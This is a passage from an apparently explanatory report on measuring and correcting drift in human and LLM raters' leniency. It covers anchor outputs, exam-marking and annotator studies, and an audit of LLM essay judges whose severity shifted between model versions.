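The correlation between rounds can be perfect even if every rater has become much stricter. Suppose version 1 of an AI model averages 5.0 in round 1 and version 2 averages 5.3 in round 2. If the same raters also became 0.5 points stricter between rounds, the true improvement is 0.8 points. If they became 0.5 points more lenient, version 2 is 0.2 points worse than version 1. Every score in the second round contains the same shift, so adding raters or new outputs cannot separate it from the change in quality.

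Anchor outputs can. If the raters score some of version 1's old answers again in round 2 and the average falls from 5.0 to 4.5, the answers have not changed, so the raters must have. The correction is:

change in quality = change in the average score − change in the anchors' average score

In this example, that is 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8. Chen and colleagues applied the same idea, using unchanged AI models to show that Arena voters had become pickier.

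Anchors also show which raters have changed. If Ana, Ben and Chloe lower their anchor scores by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 points, the shared shift is −0.5, and their individual changes relative to that shift are −0.2, 0 and +0.2. Random error in the anchor scores limits the precision of these estimates. If that error is typically 1 point per score, one rater's average change over 50 anchors has a standard error of 0.2.

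Adding raters improves the estimate of the shared shift more than adding anchors does. Suppose ten raters each rescore 50 anchors, and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.3. Random error contributes 0.06 points to the standard error of the shared shift and the individual changes contribute 0.09, which combine to give 0.11. Doubling the number of anchors reduces the standard error to about 0.105, while doubling the number of raters reduces it to 0.08.

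Anchors can mislead in several ways. Raters who recognise an old answer may repeat their old score, which hides the drift. Mixing anchors with new outputs and leaving a reasonable gap between rounds helps prevent this. Anchors should also cover the whole range of quality, because raters may become stricter about weak answers but not about strong ones. If the new models are much better, old answers may also look worse by comparison. The drop in anchor scores is then real, but raters may not mark the new outputs down by the same amount.

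### Evidence on human raters

Examination boards have monitored drift in markers' severity for longer than AI developers have monitored it in raters. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report for England's National Assessment Agency, describes how the agency checked markers of a national English writing test in 2008, using scripts for which a panel of experts had agreed the right marks. On the shorter writing task, new markers were at first 0.9 marks too severe on average, and experienced markers 0.4 marks. By the fifth check, new markers had become more lenient by half a mark and experienced markers by a quarter of a mark, which brought both groups closer to the experts' marks.

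This is the kind of shared drift that anchors reveal. Without the expert marks, the pupils' writing would have seemed to improve. However, the changes were small, and most of the others tested in the report were not statistically significant. The markers knew which scripts were checks and that they could lose their jobs for marking badly, so they may have been more careful than usual.

The shared shift can be small over longer periods too. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes drift between administrations of school tests. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable, scoring of short answers in English became slightly more severe, and essay scores moved in different directions depending on the trait. The net effect on pupils' results was less than one point on scales that covered 432 to 582 points. Individual raters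 may still have drifted, since one rater's growing severity can offset another's growing leniency.

Individual raters were less stable in *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covers a large group of raters in a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. Their severity and consistency were unstable enough to make predictions from one administration to the next "difficult, although not impossible". Uto cites earlier research, including work on classroom observation, in which some raters kept the same severity and others changed gradually. These findings don't give a single rate of drift for human raters, because the tasks, the training and the time between rounds differ.

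Studies of annotators more often measure whether people repeat their own judgements. The standard method is to give them some of the same items again after a delay, which *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes as slow and expensive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in the opposite order. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.21 points on the three questions they answered.

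Those figures are small, but they are averages of absolute changes, which ignore direction. If a third of the ratings moved by one point, half of them up and half down, average leniency did not change. If they all moved down, raters became stricter by 0.33 points on average. A developer who repeats ratings should therefore also report the average change with its sign, both for each rater and for the whole group. These annotators were judging how similar two responses were, and their stability on that task may not carry over to judgements of quality.

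Some repeated judgements differ in ways that have nothing to do with leniency. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but chose different labels. The change was systematic, because the later labels followed much the same sequence of functions but started one step away. A study of one person can't show how common this is, but it suggests that raters may be stable on the clearly defined part of a task and unstable on the interpretive part.

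Annotating can also change the annotators. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a test for this, in which annotators label the same texts before and after a project. If their standards change because they have learned the guidelines, their later scores may be better, and adjusting those scores to match the original standard would be a mistake.

### A comparison with teachers

Education researchers have much more data on how stable teachers' effects on test scores are from year to year. Goldhaber and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which estimates for the same teacher in adjacent years had correlations of about 0.3 in reading and 0.5 in mathematics. We can't infer from these correlations how stable raters are, because a teacher faces a new class each year and influences pupils' learning, while a rater applies a standard to a finished output.

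Sampling error can make teachers look much less consistent than they are. Goldhaber and colleagues compared the effects of 21,633 North Carolina elementary teachers in reading and mathematics from 1999 to 2005. Between consecutive years, the correlation across subjects was 0.3 to 0.4 before correction for sampling error and 0.5 to 0.6 afterwards.

Within a single year, the corrected correlation was higher, at 0.8 to 0.9. That may be too high as a measure of the teachers themselves, because anything unusual about a class that year affects its results in both subjects. An analyst can make the same mistake with raters. If Ana is tired for a week and gives low scores for both accuracy and style, comparing two halves of that week's scores will make her severity look stable, although it may be gone by the next round. The analyst needs scores from different rounds to test whether severity lasts.

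### Twelve LLM essay graders and five version changes

The most detailed study of stability in LLM judges is Sunkavalli's audit from August 2026. It was pre-registered, meaning its hypotheses and the rules for testing them were fixed before data collection. Its twelve LLM judges marked each Portuguese practice essay three times, and their average severities spanned the 219 points out of 1,000 described earlier. Eleven of the judges also marked 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already scored separately. On each of four sets of essays, the two people's averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the highest and lowest LLM averages differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, but when measured by standard deviation, the differences between LLM judges were still 8 to 15 times those between the trained raters.

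Sunkavalli then compared older and newer versions on the Portuguese essays. In the table, a negative number means that the judge scored below the human marks on average, and the last column uses unrounded averages:

| Version change | Older version | Newer version | Change in leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
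| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 |

To check whether chance could explain these shifts, Sunkavalli repeatedly flipped the signs of the changes at random and recorded the largest average change each time. All five real shifts exceeded the 99% threshold from this test.

The direction of change was unpredictable. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. The five changes average −11 points, but the average absolute change is 79 points, which is larger than the standard deviation of 64 points between the twelve judges. The correlation between the older and newer versions' leniency is about 0.03. Five overlapping pairs are far too few to estimate a correlation, but there is no sign that a developer could use the old version's leniency to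 correct the new one, so it is safer to treat a new version as a new rater.

Sunkavalli expected updates to change a judge's severity but not its agreement with the human marks. But agreement changed in four of the five cases, so monitoring it can catch some updates. With 20 essays, however, monitoring agreement had only a 77% chance of detecting the largest shift, the 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. It also does not show whether the judge has become stricter or by how much.

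Scoring the same anchor essays with both versions works better. For each essay, the analyst subtracts the old score from the new one, then tests whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four shifts. The differences varied between essays with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so an average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. Twenty essays are therefore enough to detect a shift of 133 points but not one of 19, which took about 100 essays. Sunkavalli estimated these chances by repeatedly drawing small sets from existing scores, an exercise added after the registration. Nobody has yet run the 20-essay check over a series of real updates.

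Anchors can also correct the shift once the developer has found it. If a school switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the same essays would score 133 points lower. Adjusting each version with 100 human-marked essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, and the error was at most 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

The adjustment improved the scores of individual essays much less. Across the judges, the typical difference from the human marks fell only from 191 to 160 points, because subtracting a constant doesn't remove a judge's reactions to particular essays. With a pass mark of 600 and the human marks as the standard, Nova Lite's original scores wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Its adjusted scores wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. A single adjustment also could not suit every essay because severity varied with essay quality. The LLM judges were harsher towards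 strong essays than weak ones in two of the four English sets, and harsher towards weak ones in another.

In another registered test, Sunkavalli checked whether severity changes how the judges rank by agreement with the human marks. This involved estimating each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracting it from the scores for the other half and ranking the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but none counted as a real reversal, because the largest was 0.029 on the kappa scale and chance could produce 0.107 in this test.

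We can learn little from this result about rankings of AI models by their scores, because it ranks the judges rather than the essays. The test was also too weak to settle the ranking of the judges, since the five best before correction were only 0.031 apart and it could not have confirmed a reversal of that size. Every judge also marked every essay, so no essay could have benefited from being assigned more lenient judges.

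The study has other limits. All the judges ran on one commercial platform, and a change in the platform's software could have contributed to the shifts. The human marks for the Portuguese essays are an imperfect standard. Rewording the instructions barely changed the judges' severity ranking in Portuguese (Kendall's τ of 0.89) but changed it considerably in English (0.56). The registration is hard to verify because the author controlled the record of when the protocol was fixed and uploaded the public copy only after collecting the data.

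The study also compares different versions, so it does not show that one fixed version drifts over months. Sunkavalli had each judge score twelve fixed essays at intervals to check for unannounced changes, but only during the collection period. The provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through, so developers can't count on being able to rescore old outputs with the old judge. Saving anchor scores while the old version is still available would help.

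### Raters who come and go

Only raters who take part in more than one round provide evidence about whether leniency is stable. Suppose 100 people rate in round 1 and 100 in round 2, but only 20 rate in both. The correlation between rounds must be estimated from those 20, and with so few, the corrected interval calculated earlier ran from about zero to above 1. The other 160 people still help to estimate the quality of the AI models and how much leniency varies within each round. If a contractor gives everyone a new identifier in each round, the 20 can't be matched across rounds, and the correlation can't be estimated.

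Raters who stay may also be unusual. If a developer drops raters whose scores have drifted, the remaining ones will look stable, and the correlation between their leniencies in different rounds will overstate how stable new recruits will be. Departures can also look like a shared drift. If the most severe raters leave, the average score rises although nobody has changed. Even when raters leave at random, replacing all 20 members of a pool whose leniencies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points changes its average leniency by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.16 points.

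In the English examination, past data became less useful as the group's membership changed. The group's characteristics became more stable when it kept its members, but years with few returning raters and many newcomers disrupted that stability. This is a reason to keep a core of the same raters from round to round, which also keeps the rounds connected. Newcomers have no past leniency estimates, so the best initial estimate of their leniency is their group's average. A developer can quickly improve on this estimate by having newcomers score anchors before they rate anything new.
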